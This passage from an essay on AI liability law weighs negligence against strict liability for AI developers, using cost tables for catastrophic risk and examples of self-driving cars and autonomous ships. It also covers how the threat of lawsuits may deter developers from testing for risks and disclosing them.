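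Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's claim that negligence law cannot address the decision whether to engage in a dangerous activity. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug it should have known was too harmful for anyone to use. An English judge said that people should not play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk to others. A court could similarly find that a developer should not have released a model. This is a good answer for a single decision to release, but it does not solve the problem in the table, because a court is unlikely to call an operator negligent for making four safe voyages instead of two.

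Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability ignores benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. A model that finds flaws in software could help criminals attack networks and help others defend them. If the developer must pay for damage from the attacks but receives little of the value of the better defences, it may withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would limit liability without fault mainly to physical injuries, under a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. The argument depends on three conditions:

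- The AI firms can prevent the harm most cheaply.
- Consumers have little incentive to avoid risky products, partly because their health insurers do not charge them more for using such products.
- Accidents are independent enough for firms to insure against them.

A passenger in a self-driving car fits these conditions well, but the skipper does not, because he is a professional who can prevent a collision by giving way, and his insurer can charge him more for a bad record. Logue rejects such a scheme for financial advice, because a market crash can affect every customer at once and the adviser cannot control it. But Logue would hold an AI adviser strictly liable for carrying out an instruction wrongly, such as buying the wrong number of shares. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also argues against applying strict liability to all harm from AI.

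#### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Strict liability can encourage too little care if an accident would bankrupt the firm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. In choosing among three safety programmes, the developer considers what each one costs and the chance of losing all its assets, but society would also bear the harm the developer could not pay for.

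| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the developer, although the comprehensive one is best for society. A negligence rule can improve the developer's choice. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer could spend $50 million on it and owe nothing after a catastrophe, which is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million.

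Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule also gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive programme. On these figures, the incentive is too weak, because if the court required that programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. It might still do so to protect its reputation, but it would save money by being negligent. A liability cap has a similar effect, because the developer ignores any harm above the cap.

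### Less care around cautious machines

When an AI agent reliably avoids accidents, the people around it may take less care. A driver can cut in front of a self-driving car because it will brake, and a skipper can delay giving way to an autonomous freighter because it will avoid the collision.

Suppose cutting in saves a driver time worth $1, and a crash would cost $20,000. With a human driver behind, cutting in causes a crash once in 5,000 attempts, so the expected loss is $4. A self-driving car reacts faster, so cutting in front of one causes a crash only once in 50,000 attempts, and the expected loss is $0.40. A driver who must pay for any crash will cut in front of the self-driving car but not the human driver.

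Each attempt to cut in is less dangerous than before, but drivers may make many more of them. If they cut in more than ten times as often, the total number of crashes will rise. Passengers in the self-driving car also have to put up with sudden braking, and nobody is liable for that unless someone suffers harm.

Full strict liability would make matters worse. If the self-driving car's owner had to pay for every crash, another driver who was careless would bear none of the cost and might cut in even where a crash was likely. Reducing that driver's compensation for their own fault, as proportional fault does, would restore some of the incentive to drive carefully, but not all of it, because the machine's caution has made a crash less likely. Police fines for dangerous driving would help more, since they do not depend on whether a crash happens, and the car's cameras could supply the evidence.

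Developers could also deter careless people by making their machines less predictable or less willing to yield, but this would put those people in danger. It would be hard to justify at sea, where the stand-on vessel must eventually act to avoid a collision even if the other ship is in the wrong.

### Whether liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because test results can help claimants prove that a product caused harm. The results can also prove that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Lawsuits can discourage makers of chemicals and cars in the same way, but regulators can require them to test their products or report hazards. Ramakrishnan considers the problem especially serious for frontier AI, because society depends on developers to discover what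 their models might do.

Proportional fault creates the same temptation not to look for flaws. The developer in the running example bears 15% of the loss partly because nothing suggests that it knew its software turned late. If its tests had shown this and it had sold the software anyway, a court might add 10 percentage points to its share, which would cost it $600,000. But a developer that finds the flaw and fixes it avoids the accident. The temptation is therefore strongest when a flaw would be expensive to fix.

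Liability can also reward a developer for making harm hard to trace. Suppose a developer can either offer a model through its own servers, which keep logs, or publish it for anyone to download. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model the criminal used. The developer may therefore prefer to publish the model, even though that makes misuse more likely.

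Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Claimants would no longer need evidence of carelessness to win, but such evidence could still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would become more damaging to the developer, because a claimant who had it would need little else. Under negligence, a developer that published a dangerous model to avoid creating evidence would at least risk being found careless for doing so.

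There are several replies to Ramakrishnan's argument, some of them in the article itself. Lawsuits can uncover information as well as discourage it, because claimants who must prove carelessness have a reason to investigate. Private lawsuits have helped start car recalls this way. In a case over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

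Courts can also treat a failure to test as a serious fault, so that a developer gains little by not knowing about a flaw. The European directive does something similar, because its defence for undiscoverable defects depends on what science could have revealed rather than on what the manufacturer knew. Faulting developers for not testing works better for familiar risks than for new ones, where a court may not know which test the developer should have run.

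Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could award extra damages against developers that fail to investigate harm, disclose it or hire independent auditors. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired auditors could be personally liable. These penalties would make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of harm, but they would apply only after someone wins a lawsuit. The threat of being sued would also still give developers a reason to hide what they found.

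Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that governments should require frontier developers to investigate risks before anyone suffers harm, and should let independent experts check the work. California and New York have passed laws that require these developers to disclose their safety protocols. Those laws do not cover developers of ordinary ship navigation programs, and the IMO's safety code is still voluntary.
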